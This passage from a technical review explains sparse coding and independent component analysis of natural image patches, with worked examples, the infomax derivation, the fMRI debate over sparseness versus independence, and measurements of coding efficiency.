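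The exponential factor is a low-pass filter. It is 0.94 at 100 cycles per picture, 0.37 at 200 and 0.07 at 256, the highest frequency that 512 pixels can represent along a row. A square grid can represent frequencies of up to 362 cycles per picture along the diagonals. Those above 256 have no horizontal or vertical counterparts, so leaving them in would have introduced artefacts of the pixel grid. The filter leaves the phases unchanged, so edges stay where they were.

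Olshausen and Field then trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with the penalty log(1 + s²) and λ/σ = 0.14. They updated the functions after every 100 patches, and the functions stabilised after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations. The vast majority were localised and oriented, except for a few low-frequency functions that spread more widely, and different functions responded to different scales. Together, the functions covered the full range of positions, orientations and scales. According to Olshausen and Field, no earlier algorithm of this kind had produced a complete set of functions that were localised, oriented and selective for scale. A smaller run, with 144 functions on 12 by 12 patches, gave the same kind of result.

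Olshausen and Field compared the learned functions with the random functions from which training had started. Entropy per coefficient fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, and kurtosis rose from 7 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The random functions are a useful baseline because inference pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the basis functions are. This alone gave a kurtosis of 7, well above the Gaussian value of 0. The entropy values depend on the step size used to round the coefficients, here 0.04. Halving the step would add about one bit to both values, so the difference of 0.6 bits is more meaningful than either value.

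Since basis functions are not receptive fields, Olshausen and Field also measured how each coefficient responded to a single spot of light at each position in the patch. The resulting maps closely resembled the basis functions but covered a somewhat smaller area. They attributed the difference to the sparseness penalty, which makes each unit more selective.

Olshausen and Field concluded that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They did not find this surprising, because they thought it reflected the localised, oriented structure of the images. The sparseness penalty alone would not produce edges. Whitened Gaussian data have the same distribution after any rotation, so a model trained on them would not favour edges over other features.

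The claim that sparseness is sufficient assumes the rest of the set-up, including a linear model, whitened images and equal variance for all coefficients.

### More basis functions than dimensions

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) defines a code as overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. An input can have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. The frequencies below 200 cycles per picture, which the 1996 filter mostly passes, fill a disc that covers π · 200²/512², or 48%, of the available frequency plane, corresponding to about 123 of the 256 dimensions of a 16 by 16 patch. The 192 basis functions of 1996 were therefore fewer than the pixels but probably more than the effective dimensions.

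The worked example is overcomplete, with three basis functions for two pixels. Suppose every patch is a multiple of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The three basis functions can represent every patch with one coefficient, while any two would need two coefficients for at least one kind of patch. The penalty also determines which code is used when several fit the same patch. For any t, the code (t, t, 1.414(1 − t)) rebuilds (1, 1) exactly. The sum of its absolute values, for t between 0 and 1, is 1.414 + 0.586t, so minimizing the penalty gives t = 0.

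Olshausen and Field (1997) explained that the basis functions of an overcomplete code overlap and are linearly dependent. A sparse code uses only those needed for a given input, so its output is not a linear function of the input. They proposed this as an explanation for the weak nonlinearities of cortical simple cells, and they derived predictions about how units should interact when they respond to natural images.

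One practical argument for overcomplete codes is that their coefficients can change more smoothly when the image shifts slightly, because the codes can contain functions at intermediate positions. Bristow and Lucey recount an observation by Simoncelli and colleagues about wavelet codes, which use a fixed set of localised waves at several scales. An input identical to one of the waves needs a single coefficient, but a slightly altered copy can need nearly all of them. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, give a statistical argument that overcomplete codes can approximate the distribution of the data more closely.

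The early experiments used at most about twice as many basis functions as dimensions. In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland used up to ten times as many. They took about a million patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 50 natural images, and estimated that each patch had about 100 dimensions after filtering and whitening. Their first set of 100 basis functions consisted of the familiar edge-like patterns, with an average of 20 functions active per patch and an error of about 8% of the variance.

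They then trained sets that were 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, and for each size adjusted the penalty so that 10%, 5% or 1% of the coefficients were active. As either the number of functions or the sparseness increased, the single family of edge-like patterns split into several. The largest and sparsest set, with 1,024 functions, contained long ridges, round blobs without orientation at several scales, and gratings. The blobs covered the whole patch evenly, as did the ridges at each orientation, but the gratings covered the possible frequencies only sparsely.

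Blobs without orientation also appeared when Shan and colleagues penalised the pixel weights in PCA, but for a different reason. In the overcomplete code, blobs and ridges cover the same patch, and inference determines which are used for each image. A blob may overlap strongly with a long edge and still have a coefficient of zero, because a ridge describes the edge better. Olshausen and colleagues suggested that blobs encode corners, line endings and junctions, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their results show that the learned functions are typically edges when their number is close to the number of dimensions, and become more varied as the number increases beyond that.

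Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, measured the benefit of larger, more diverse sets of basis functions. At a fixed level of error, these sets gave a lower sum of absolute coefficients, and the coefficients fell off more steeply in size. But using the more diverse sets to remove noise from images brought only a modest improvement.

### Shifted copies and convolutional sparse coding

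Many of the functions in a learned set are copies of one another at different positions. Part of the reason is the way in which patches are cut. Consider a row of nine pixels that contains the pattern (1, −1) twice:

0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0

Cutting the row into blocks of three gives (0, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0). One pattern produces three different blocks, so a model that must rebuild each block separately needs a different basis function for each. Bristow and Lucey cite 2010 work by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues that criticised patch-based training for this reason.

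Convolutional sparse coding models the whole image at once instead of dividing it into blocks. Each basis function can appear at any position, so it has a map of coefficients, with one entry for each position in the image, instead of a single coefficient. The model reconstructs the image by placing a copy of each function at every position, multiplying it by the map's entry there, and adding up the copies. For each function, this operation is called convolution. In the row of nine pixels, the single function (1, −1) is now enough, and its map has a 1 at the third and seventh positions and zeros elsewhere. The objective is still half the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute values of all the entries, with the length of each function capped at one.

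Several groups developed this model in stages. In 1999 Lewicki and Sejnowski found sparse coefficients, each with a value and a position in time, for signals described by a fixed set of functions. Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki, in *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, then learned a small number of functions and repeated them across space and scale. Bristow and Lucey credit Grosse and colleagues with the full algorithm in 2007, which both learned the functions and extended the inference to two dimensions.

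With K functions, the model has K coefficients for every pixel, so the matrix of overlaps between all the shifted copies is too big to write out for large images. Researchers therefore split the problem into two easier parts and alternate between them. The first part is the reconstruction error, which they handle efficiently by describing the image as a sum of waves, because convolution then becomes multiplication at each frequency. The second part is the penalty, which they handle by moving every coefficient a fixed amount towards zero and stopping at zero, just as the worked example took 0.1 off the overlap of 1.414.

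Convolution removes only shifted copies of basis functions, which leaves a smaller and more varied set. Edges that differ in angle or width still need separate basis functions, since a shift cannot turn one into the other.

Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland handled small shifts differently, by pairing basis functions. Each pair has an amplitude, which gives the strength of a feature, and a phase, which mixes the two functions and so moves the feature slightly. They trained 400 pairs on 20 by 20 patches from nature films, penalizing both the amplitudes and rapid changes in them. The two functions in each learned pair were the same local wave with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, although the training objective did not require this. When a feature moved in the film, its amplitude stayed stable while its phase rose steadily.

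### Colour in natural scenes

The same model also applies to data without spatial layout, where the comparison with PCA is particularly clear. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, studied the colours of more than 225 million single pixels from 503 calibrated photographs in five public collections. They represented each pixel by the simulated responses of the three types of cone in the human eye, which are most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. The data therefore have only three dimensions, so their distribution can be plotted directly.

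PCA gave three components that closely matched an earlier analysis by Ruderman and colleagues. The first, L + M + S, measures lightness. The second, 2S − (L + M), compares the short-wavelength cones with the other two types, and the third, L − M, compares the long- and medium-wavelength cones. The second and third match how cells in the retina, and in the relay between the eye and the cortex, combine cone signals. The components do not match the colours that people regard as basic. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Ewald Hering argued that red, green, blue and yellow are unique hues, meaning people do not see them as mixtures of other colours, and that no colour looks both red and green, or both blue and yellow.

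The components with the least variance depart furthest from a Gaussian. The lightness component had more than ten times the variance of the second component, and the third had the least. After whitening, which Belsten and colleagues call sphering, kurtosis was −0.6 for lightness, 4.3 for the second component and 27.0 for the third. Strong colours are rare, but much more common than in Gaussian data with the same variance. The tails were also lopsided. For example, L − M had more extreme values on the positive side than on the negative side.

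Because of this asymmetry, Belsten and colleagues allowed only coefficients of zero or more, so that a direction and its opposite need separate basis functions. They otherwise minimized the same function as in the worked example, half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. Covering three dimensions with nonnegative coefficients requires at least four basis functions, and they trained sets of four to eight.

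With four basis functions, the model learned red, yellow-green, a bluish black and a bluish white, and no other function represented blue. When a fifth was added, it represented blue instead. With six, the model added green and the yellow-green function moved towards yellow, so the set was red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. A seventh function split black into two dark colours, and an eighth added violet. Training six functions on each of the five collections separately gave the same general arrangement.

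Belsten and colleagues compared the six learned functions with two alternatives that kept black and white but changed the four hues. One used the cone-opponent directions from PCA, and the other used teal, lime, orange and purple. Across a range of λ values, the learned set had both a smaller error and a smaller sum of coefficients. Rotating the learned hues in either direction also raised the training loss. These comparisons confirm that training worked, but they favour the learned set because training minimises the same loss. The match with the unique hues is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no information about how people name or perceive colours.

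The model also reproduced the mutual exclusion of opposite colours. The coefficients for red and green were never active together, nor were those for blue and yellow or for black and white. Two opposed functions largely cancel each other, so using both would increase the penalty with little benefit to the reconstruction. When Belsten and colleagues replaced inference with simple filters, each computing its overlap with the colour and setting negative results to zero, red and green responded together to some colours, as did blue and yellow. The basis functions were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the nonlinear inference.

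Nothing in the cost function makes six the right number of functions. Belsten and colleagues chose six because that set matched the unique hues and was the only one to give three exclusive pairs. People differ considerably in which hues they call unique, so the comparison is of their overall arrangement, not their precise angles. Searches for cells tuned to the unique hues have also been largely inconclusive.

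The study deliberately leaves out spatial structure. Earlier work applied sparse coding and ICA to patches of colour photographs and obtained Gabor-like patterns with opposed colours, but none of these sets of patterns lined up with the unique hues. Belsten and colleagues suggest this may be because patches mix spatial statistics with colour statistics, which obscures the structure specific to colour.

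## Independence: ICA and how it relates to sparse coding

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses among the rotations of whitened patches by requiring the outputs to be independent. The model is again x = As. In the basic form of ICA, A is square and invertible, and the coefficients s, which the ICA literature calls sources, are independent of one another. An algorithm receives only x and has to find a filter matrix W whose outputs u = Wx reproduce the sources. The usual illustration is a room where several people talk at once and each of several microphones records a different mixture of their voices.

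No algorithm can recover the order or the scale of the sources, because swapping two sources along with their basis functions, or doubling a basis function and halving its source, leaves every patch unchanged. An algorithm therefore succeeds if each output equals one source times a constant.

### The condition for recovery

ICA can recover all the sources only if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) credits the exact conditions to Pierre Comon (1994).

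The reason is easiest to see after whitening. If the sources have variance 1 and the data are white, the outputs are u = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Suppose Q mixes some sources and the outputs are still independent. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the 1950s that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. A rotation can't spread just one source over several outputs, so at least two sources appear in more than one output, and these must be Gaussian. So if at most one source is Gaussian, Q can only reorder the sources and change their signs.

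ICA cannot identify Gaussian sources, because whitened Gaussian data look the same after every rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in multivariate statistics. Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden variables, can determine Gaussian variables only up to a rotation. Assuming non-Gaussian variables removes this ambiguity and leads to ICA. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, calls this assumption the fundamental difference between ICA and classical multivariate methods.

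### Two sources rotated by 45 degrees

Take two independent sources with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. Scaled to variance 1, its density is (1/√2)exp(−√2|s|) and its kurtosis is 3. A rotation by 45 degrees, with a reflection, mixes the sources into

x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Both mixtures have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The covariance matrix is the identity, as it was for the sources, so no method based on covariance can detect the mixing.

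Kurtosis does detect it. If a filter gives the sources weights w₁ and w₂ whose squares sum to 1, the kurtosis of its output is w₁⁴k₁ + w₂⁴k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the kurtoses of the sources. For x₁ this is ¼ · 3 + ¼ · 3 = 1.5. A filter 30 degrees away from a true axis gives 1.9, one 15 degrees away gives 2.6, and one along the axis gives 3. An algorithm that turns the filter to increase kurtosis will therefore align it with a true axis. With two Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so this method cannot find the axes.

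The mixtures are also dependent. The squares x₁² and x₂² have a covariance of 1.5, so when one mixture is large in magnitude, the other tends to be too. The right rotation removes this dependence completely for this pair of sources, but not for the filter outputs that Simoncelli and Olshausen measured on photographs.

FastICA, a widely used algorithm, finds the axis in a few steps. Each step of the kurtosis version replaces the filter w with the average of x(w · x)³ minus 3w, then rescales the result to length 1. For the Laplace pair, this amounts to cubing the weight w gives to each source and rescaling. A filter with weights (0.8, 0.6) moves to (0.92, 0.39), then to (0.997, 0.075), and the third step brings it within a thousandth of the true axis.

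### The infomax rule

Bell and Sejnowski used an algorithm of their own, called infomax, which they had introduced in 1995 to separate mixed sounds. It passes each filter output through an S-shaped function, the logistic sigmoid g(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which squashes the output into the range from 0 to 1. It then adjusts W to make the joint entropy of the squashed outputs y = g(u) as large as possible. For two outputs, the joint entropy is

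H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂)

The last term is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one output reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero only if the two are independent, and squashing doesn't change it. Maximising the joint entropy therefore favours outputs that have little mutual information and are each spread evenly between 0 and 1.

These two aims can conflict, but the same W achieves both if g is the cumulative distribution function of the sources, which gives the probability that a source is at or below a given value. Squashing then spreads each recovered source evenly, so the W that recovers the sources maximises the individual entropies and brings the mutual information to zero. Bell and Sejnowski credit the proof to Nadal and Parga. In practice the distribution of the sources is unknown, so the choice of g is a guess.

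Apart from a constant, the joint entropy equals the average over patches of

ln|det W| + ln g′(u₁) + ln g′(u₂) + …

The determinant det W is the factor by which W changes volumes. The first term increases as the filters spread the cloud of patches out, and it drops to minus infinity as two filters become identical, because W then flattens the cloud. The other terms contain g′, the slope of the sigmoid, which is greatest at zero, so they increase as the outputs shrink. Maximizing these terms alone would shrink every filter to zero. Together, the terms favour distinct filters whose outputs are usually small.

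The gradient of this expression gives a learning rule. For the logistic sigmoid, the slope of ln g′(u) is 1 − 2y, and after each patch the filters change in proportion to

(Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2y)xᵀ

The first part comes from the determinant and the second from the sigmoid. Amari and colleagues proposed multiplying this by WᵀW, which gives

[I + (1 − 2y)uᵀ]W

This version needs no matrix inverse and converges several orders of magnitude faster on unwhitened data. Suppose a patch produces the outputs u = (4, 0.5). Then 1 − 2y is (−0.96, −0.24), and the matrix in brackets has rows (−2.86, −0.48) and (−0.98, 0.88). The first filter responded strongly, so it shrinks by 2.86 times itself, scaled by a small learning rate. The second responded weakly, so it grows. Because both outputs were positive, the update also subtracts some of each filter from the other, which makes them less likely to respond together.

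Learning stops when these changes average to zero, which requires the average of (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ to be zero for every pair of different outputs. The factor 2yᵢ − 1 equals tanh(uᵢ/2), which is about uᵢ/2 − uᵢ³/24 for small uᵢ. The condition therefore involves the average of uᵢ³uⱼ as well as the covariance, and this fourth-order average can distinguish one rotation of whitened data from another.

### Edge filters from four pictures

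Bell and Sejnowski trained infomax on the 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from which they had obtained wave-like principal components. They multiplied the ZCA-whitened patches by 2, because the logistic version of infomax settles at an output variance of about 4. W started as the identity matrix. They went through the patches 30 times, updating W after every 50 patches, which took two hours on a workstation of the time. Random starting points gave qualitatively similar results.

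The 144 filters were localised and mostly oriented. In *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, Bell and Sejnowski roughly sorted them into one for overall brightness, 106 oriented filters (37 vertical, 34 horizontal and 35 diagonal) and 37 small checkerboards.

The mean kurtosis of the filter outputs was 10.04 for ICA, 4.5 for ZCA and 3.74 for PCA. The ZCA and PCA values are well above zero because many kinds of filter give peaked outputs on photographs, so only the difference between these values and ICA's is evidence for the ICA filters. All three sets of outputs are uncorrelated, so the difference must come from the choice of rotation. It supports Field's argument that localised, oriented filters give sparse responses on natural scenes.

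Bell and Sejnowski also plotted the joint distribution of pairs of outputs and compared it with the product of the two separate distributions, which would equal the joint distribution if the outputs were independent. For peaked variables, the product has diamond-shaped contours, like those of the two Laplace sources before mixing. Only the ICA outputs came close to this shape, and they were still not fully independent.

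Most of the filters responded to fine detail, whereas simple cells cover a range of several octaves. Bell and Sejnowski explain that fine filters are smaller, so more of them are needed to cover the patch. They also acknowledge Roland Baddeley's objection that maximising kurtosis would give filters only two pixels wide. Most of the filters with the highest kurtosis were indeed very thin edge detectors.

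### Local filters, extended basis functions

The filters were compact, but the corresponding basis functions looked like long edges that stretched across much of the patch. Both come from the same learned rotation. If w is a pattern learned on whitened patches and C is the pixel covariance matrix, then, up to scale, the filter for the original patches is C^(−1/2)w and the basis function is C^(1/2)w. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) applies the whitening, and multiplying by C^(1/2) undoes it.

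The pair of pixels with correlation 0.9 shows the difference. If the learned pattern is (1, 0), a single whitened pixel, its filter is the ZCA filter (1.94, −1.22) and its basis function is (0.85, 0.53), a smooth patch of light over both pixels. In photographs, amplitude falls as 1/f, so C^(−1/2) multiplies each wave in the pattern by roughly its frequency f, and C^(1/2) divides it by roughly f. Relative to a wave of 16 cycles, a wave of 4 cycles therefore has 16 times as much weight in the basis function as in the filter. The extra weight on broad waves extends the edge beyond the small region that the filter uses.

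The two methods appear to disagree because Olshausen and Field obtained their localised basis functions from pictures they had already whitened and low-pass filtered. Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on the same preprocessed pictures and also obtained localised basis functions, at several scales and qualitatively similar to Olshausen and Field's. In whitened pictures C is already close to the identity over the frequencies that remain, so basis functions and filters look alike. Undoing the whitening would stretch Olshausen and Field's functions into extended edges.

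### Sparse coding as a probability model

Sparse coding and infomax started from different objectives, but both can be derived from one probability model. Olshausen set out the derivation in 1996, noting that Pearlmutter and Parra, and MacKay, had also recently connected infomax with maximum likelihood. Suppose that each patch arises in two steps. First, independent coefficients are drawn from a prior distribution, meaning the distribution that the model assumes before it sees a patch. Then the basis functions add up, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_N on every pixel:

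P(s) ∝ exp(−β[S(s₁) + S(s₂) + …])

P(x | s, A) ∝ exp(−|x − As|²/2σ_N²)

Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives, up to a constant,

(1/2σ_N²) · (|x − As|² + 2σ_N²β[S(s₁) + S(s₂) + …])

The expression in parentheses is the sparse coding cost, with λ = 2σ_N²β. The squared error comes from the noise and the penalty from the prior. The penalty |s| corresponds to a Laplace prior, and log(1 + s²) with β = 1 corresponds to a Cauchy prior, which has very heavy tails. Olshausen and Field's third penalty, −exp(−s²), levels off for large s, so the corresponding density doesn't approach zero and isn't a proper probability distribution unless the coefficients have a limited range.

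The natural aim of learning is to choose the A that makes the observed patches most probable. Any coefficients could in principle have produced a given patch, so its probability is an integral over all of them:

P(x | A) = ∫ P(x | s, A) P(s) ds

For realistic numbers of coefficients, this integral is intractable, and the two algorithms get around it in different ways.

Olshausen and Field approximate the integral by the maximum of its integrand over the coefficients. Maximising this value means minimising the cost, which their algorithm does in two loops, first over the coefficients of each patch and then over A. Olshausen justifies the approximation by assuming low noise, so that the integrand has a narrow peak. He adds that it works partly because the prior and the noise distribution are both fairly smooth with a single peak.

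Bell and Sejnowski's method corresponds to a square, invertible A and noise that shrinks to zero. Only one set of coefficients, s = A⁻¹x, can then produce a given patch, and the integral has an exact value. Writing W = A⁻¹, u = Wx and p for the prior density of one coefficient, the logarithm is

ln P(x | A) = ln|det W| + ln p(u₁) + ln p(u₂) + …

This is the infomax objective with p in place of g′. The two are identical when g′ = p, that is, when the sigmoid g is the cumulative distribution function of the prior. For the logistic sigmoid, the equivalent sparseness penalty is 2 ln cosh(u/2). It grows like u²/4 near zero and like |u| for large |u|, so it is a smoothed version of the absolute-value penalty.

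The Laplace example shows why a sparse prior leads to independent components. The average of |u₁| + |u₂| is 1.41 along the true axes and 1.5 at 45 degrees, so minimizing this sparseness penalty gives the same rotation as maximizing independence.

### The volume of the posterior

The posterior distribution describes how probable different coefficients are once the patch is known. Olshausen and Field's shortcut uses the height of the distribution's peak and ignores the peak's width. That width depends on A, so ignoring it changes what the algorithm learns.

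In an example with one pixel, one basis function of length a and almost no noise, x = as. The true length is 3, and s has a Laplace distribution with variance 1. The posterior over s peaks at x/a, where the average sparsity penalty is 3/a. Minimizing this penalty alone would make a grow without limit, which Olshausen and Field had to prevent by adjusting the lengths of their basis functions. The exact density of x is p(x/a)/a, and its average negative logarithm is 3/a + ln a plus a constant, which is smallest at the true length, a = 3.

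The extra term, ln a, measures the width of the posterior. With a little noise, the coefficients that fit a given x occupy a range of width about σ_N/a. A longer basis function narrows this range, so a smaller share of the coefficients that the prior allows fits the patch. With many coefficients, the range becomes a volume.

In 1999 Michael Lewicki and Olshausen restored the volume by fitting a Gaussian to the peak. If ŝ denotes the best coefficients for a patch, their approximation has the form

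ln P(x | A) ≈ ln P(x, ŝ | A) − ½ ln det H + constant

H is the matrix of curvatures at the peak, AᵀA/σ_N² plus a diagonal matrix with entries βS″(ŝᵢ). A sharply curved peak is narrow and has little volume, so the second term lowers the probability. If the effect of A on ŝ within H is ignored, the update for the basis functions becomes proportional to

⟨(x − Aŝ)ŝᵀ − AH⁻¹⟩

The first part is Olshausen and Field's rule. The second shortens the basis functions, most strongly those whose coefficients are uncertain given the patch, which counteracts their growth. When A is square and the noise vanishes, H approaches AᵀA/σ_N², and the volume term −½ ln det H becomes the determinant term in infomax, ln|det W|, plus a constant.

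The omission seems to affect the scale of the model more than the kind of patterns it learns. Olshausen tried giving the coefficients a Gaussian spread around the peak while still normalising the basis functions, and preliminary tests showed no significant difference in the solution. He warned that if an algorithm also learned the shape of the prior, the omission would bias it towards flat priors, which permit perfect reconstruction. Infomax avoids this bias because it computes the integral exactly.

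### Differences that remain

Olshausen and Field's model has a noise term, so it can leave part of a patch unexplained, and Bell and Sejnowski point out that it may ignore directions in which the data vary little. Infomax has no such term and must represent every direction, which results in the 37 checkerboards. Olshausen and Field had filtered out the highest frequencies as artefacts of the pixel grid. Bell and Sejnowski kept them, arguing that they could carry information about the exact position of sharp edges, and that no part of a signal can be identified as noise from its statistics alone.

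An invertible W also limits infomax to as many basis functions as the input has dimensions. According to Olshausen, any extra outputs drop out. He considered this harmless for separating voices but a drawback for images, where overcomplete codes are desirable. An invertible W does, however, give infomax an explicit filter for every basis function and let it compute the coefficients in a single matrix multiplication, which an overcomplete model can't do.

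Infomax is designed to make the outputs independent, and they are sparse because of its assumption about the sources, whereas Olshausen and Field aim for sparseness and expect this to reduce dependence. Bell and Sejnowski note that the basic sparse coding cost function doesn't even require the coefficients to be uncorrelated.

ICA is guaranteed to recover the sources only when the data fit its model. Photographs don't fit it exactly, and Hyvärinen and colleagues report that, for images, different starting points lead to different basis functions. They suggest that there are more possible components than one run can estimate, perhaps infinitely many, and that each run returns an arbitrary subset. Runs consistently produce localised, oriented edges, but no individual edge can be considered a true source of the images.

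### Sparseness or independence

Brain imaging researchers have disputed whether ICA algorithms succeed because of independence or because of sparseness. They use ICA to split functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which track blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, into overlapping patterns of activity. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that infomax and FastICA work well on such data because they handle sparse components effectively.

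Their main evidence came from artificial images of 100 by 100 points, each with an active rectangle whose values were centred on 2 against a background centred on −1. They mixed two such images and tested whether the algorithms could separate them. The overlap of the rectangles determined whether the images were independent. With rectangles covering 15% and 20% of the area, both algorithms failed in a case where the images were independent, and succeeded when the rectangles were moved apart, which made the images dependent. With rectangles covering 4% and 5%, both succeeded whatever the overlap. In a further experiment, three people watched flashing wedges in a scanner, and the sparseness of the activity patterns again affected success more than their independence.

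Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the failures instead came from algorithm settings that did not suit the sources. At the medium and large sizes, the mixture of active and background values had two peaks and a kurtosis close to zero, but FastICA was set to use kurtosis and infomax used a sigmoid suited to a single sharp peak. Calhoun and colleagues drew independent sources with the same distributions and added a case in which the active region filled most of the image. The table gives the separation error, which ranges from 0 (perfect separation) to 1. Values below 0.1 count as good.

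| Active region | Kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, peaked sources | Infomax, flat sources | Flexible ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Infomax uses a different nonlinearity for flat sources, and the flexible algorithm, ICA-EBM, can adapt to either kind of source. Daubechies and colleagues measured sparsity by the share of the image that is active. The very large region is the least sparse case by that measure, yet the standard algorithms performed best on it. Its rare values belong to the background, and they give the distribution a long tail.

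The reply shows convincingly that the algorithms don't need a small active area, but not that infomax with a fixed sigmoid maximises independence in general. When W is restricted to rotations, its determinant is constant, so infomax minimises the average of 2 ln cosh(u/2), summed over the outputs, which is a sparseness penalty. For peaked sources, the minimum lies along the independent axes. For two independent, uniformly distributed sources, mixing raises the kurtosis from −1.2 to −0.6, and the penalty is lower for the mixture than for the sources. Bell and Sejnowski had acknowledged in 1997 that an ICA algorithm that didn't assume peaked sources would find a few flat components in images, though most would be peaked. Photographs therefore can't settle the dispute, because sparseness and independence largely agree on them.

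### How many patches ICA needs

The identifiability theorem assumes unlimited data. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, worked out how many samples ICA needs when the input has many dimensions. They studied this because the first layers of deep neural networks that classify photographs learn filters similar to those from ICA. In three such networks, they found that the kurtosis of the first-layer responses rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, when edge-like filters also formed.

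For the theory, they hid one non-Gaussian direction among d dimensions of Gaussian noise and whitened the data, so its covariance carried no information about that direction. A random starting filter has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden direction. FastICA cubes this overlap, as in the Laplace example, so the pull towards the hidden direction is about 1/d^(3/2). With unlimited data, this weak pull still finds the direction in one step, because everything else averages to zero. With n samples, the averages have a combined random error of about √(d/n), which the pull exceeds only when n is larger than about d⁴.

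Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA needs about d⁴ samples to find the direction in its first step. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, processes one sample at a time and needs about d³. The best efficient algorithms need about d². Gradient descent can also reach d² if it averages the objective over filters far from the current one, but this requires an objective matched to the data, such as kurtosis. An exhaustive search could work with a number of samples proportional to d, but its computing time would grow exponentially with d.

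For patches of 12 by 12 pixels, d is 144, so d² is about 21,000 and d⁴ is about 430 million. Bell and Sejnowski had 17,595 patches. They used infomax and reused each patch 30 times, so the theory doesn't apply directly, but the gap suggests that photographs are much easier than the artificial problem.

Ricci and colleagues found the same when they ran FastICA on patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 2d patches, the algorithm made no progress beyond its random starting point. With 2d² patches, it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start, sooner than their theory predicted. To investigate, they divided the fourth moment of the patches along the edge filters that FastICA learned by the fourth moment along random directions. This ratio would be 2 for a hidden Laplace source, and it tended towards a larger value for photographs. Because the ratio converged slowly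 as the patches grew, they think the strong non-Gaussianity of images only partly explains the early success, and that chance fluctuations at limited patch sizes may also have helped.

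## Coding efficiency: how many bits the oriented filters save

ICA and sparse coding both learn oriented filters from photographs, but that result doesn't show how much better these filters encode images than filters of other shapes. Barlow's hypothesis concerns redundancy, which can be measured in bits, so several groups have measured how many bits oriented filters save compared with PCA, other forms of whitening and raw pixels.

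### Scoring a code

A model of image patches assigns each possible patch a probability, which determines the length of the best code. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. For pixel values, the model gives a density p(x), and the code length also depends on the rounding step δ. With n pixels and a small δ, a patch takes about −log₂ p(x) − n log₂ δ bits. The second term is the same for every model, so it drops out of comparisons.

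A model's log-loss is the average of −log₂ p(x) over test patches, or the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed. It equals the true entropy of the patches plus a penalty for the model's errors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, the coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but a code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss, so the penalty is 0.53 bits. Nobody knows the true entropy of natural patches, but it is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' log-losses equals the difference between their penalties.

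Another score uses the coefficients directly. One rounds each coefficient, counts how often each value occurs and computes the entropy. The sum of these entropies is the average length of the best code that handles the coefficients one at a time. It exceeds the joint entropy by the multi-information, the total dependence left among the outputs:

I(u) = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + … − H(u₁, u₂, …)

The joint entropy of dozens of outputs is very hard to estimate, but a linear transformation with determinant 1 doesn't change it. Eichhorn and colleagues therefore scaled every filter matrix to determinant 1, so they only had to estimate the entropy of each output separately.

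If the two pixels with correlation 0.9 are jointly Gaussian, each has an entropy of 2.05 bits, leaving out the rounding term. Their principal components have entropies of 2.51 and 0.39 bits, so PCA saves 1.2 bits per patch. Every other whitening matrix, scaled to determinant 1, also saves 1.2 bits, because removing the covariance of Gaussian data removes all the dependence.

ICA can save more than PCA only if the data are not Gaussian, and even then the extra saving can be small. When two Laplace sources are mixed at 45 degrees, each mixture has an entropy of 2.01 bits and each source 1.94, so the rotation that recovers the sources saves 0.07 bits per output. As the number of sources in each mixture grows, the mixtures approach a Gaussian and the saving approaches 0.10 bits. These figures assume data that fit the ICA model perfectly.

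### Whitened pictures in 1999

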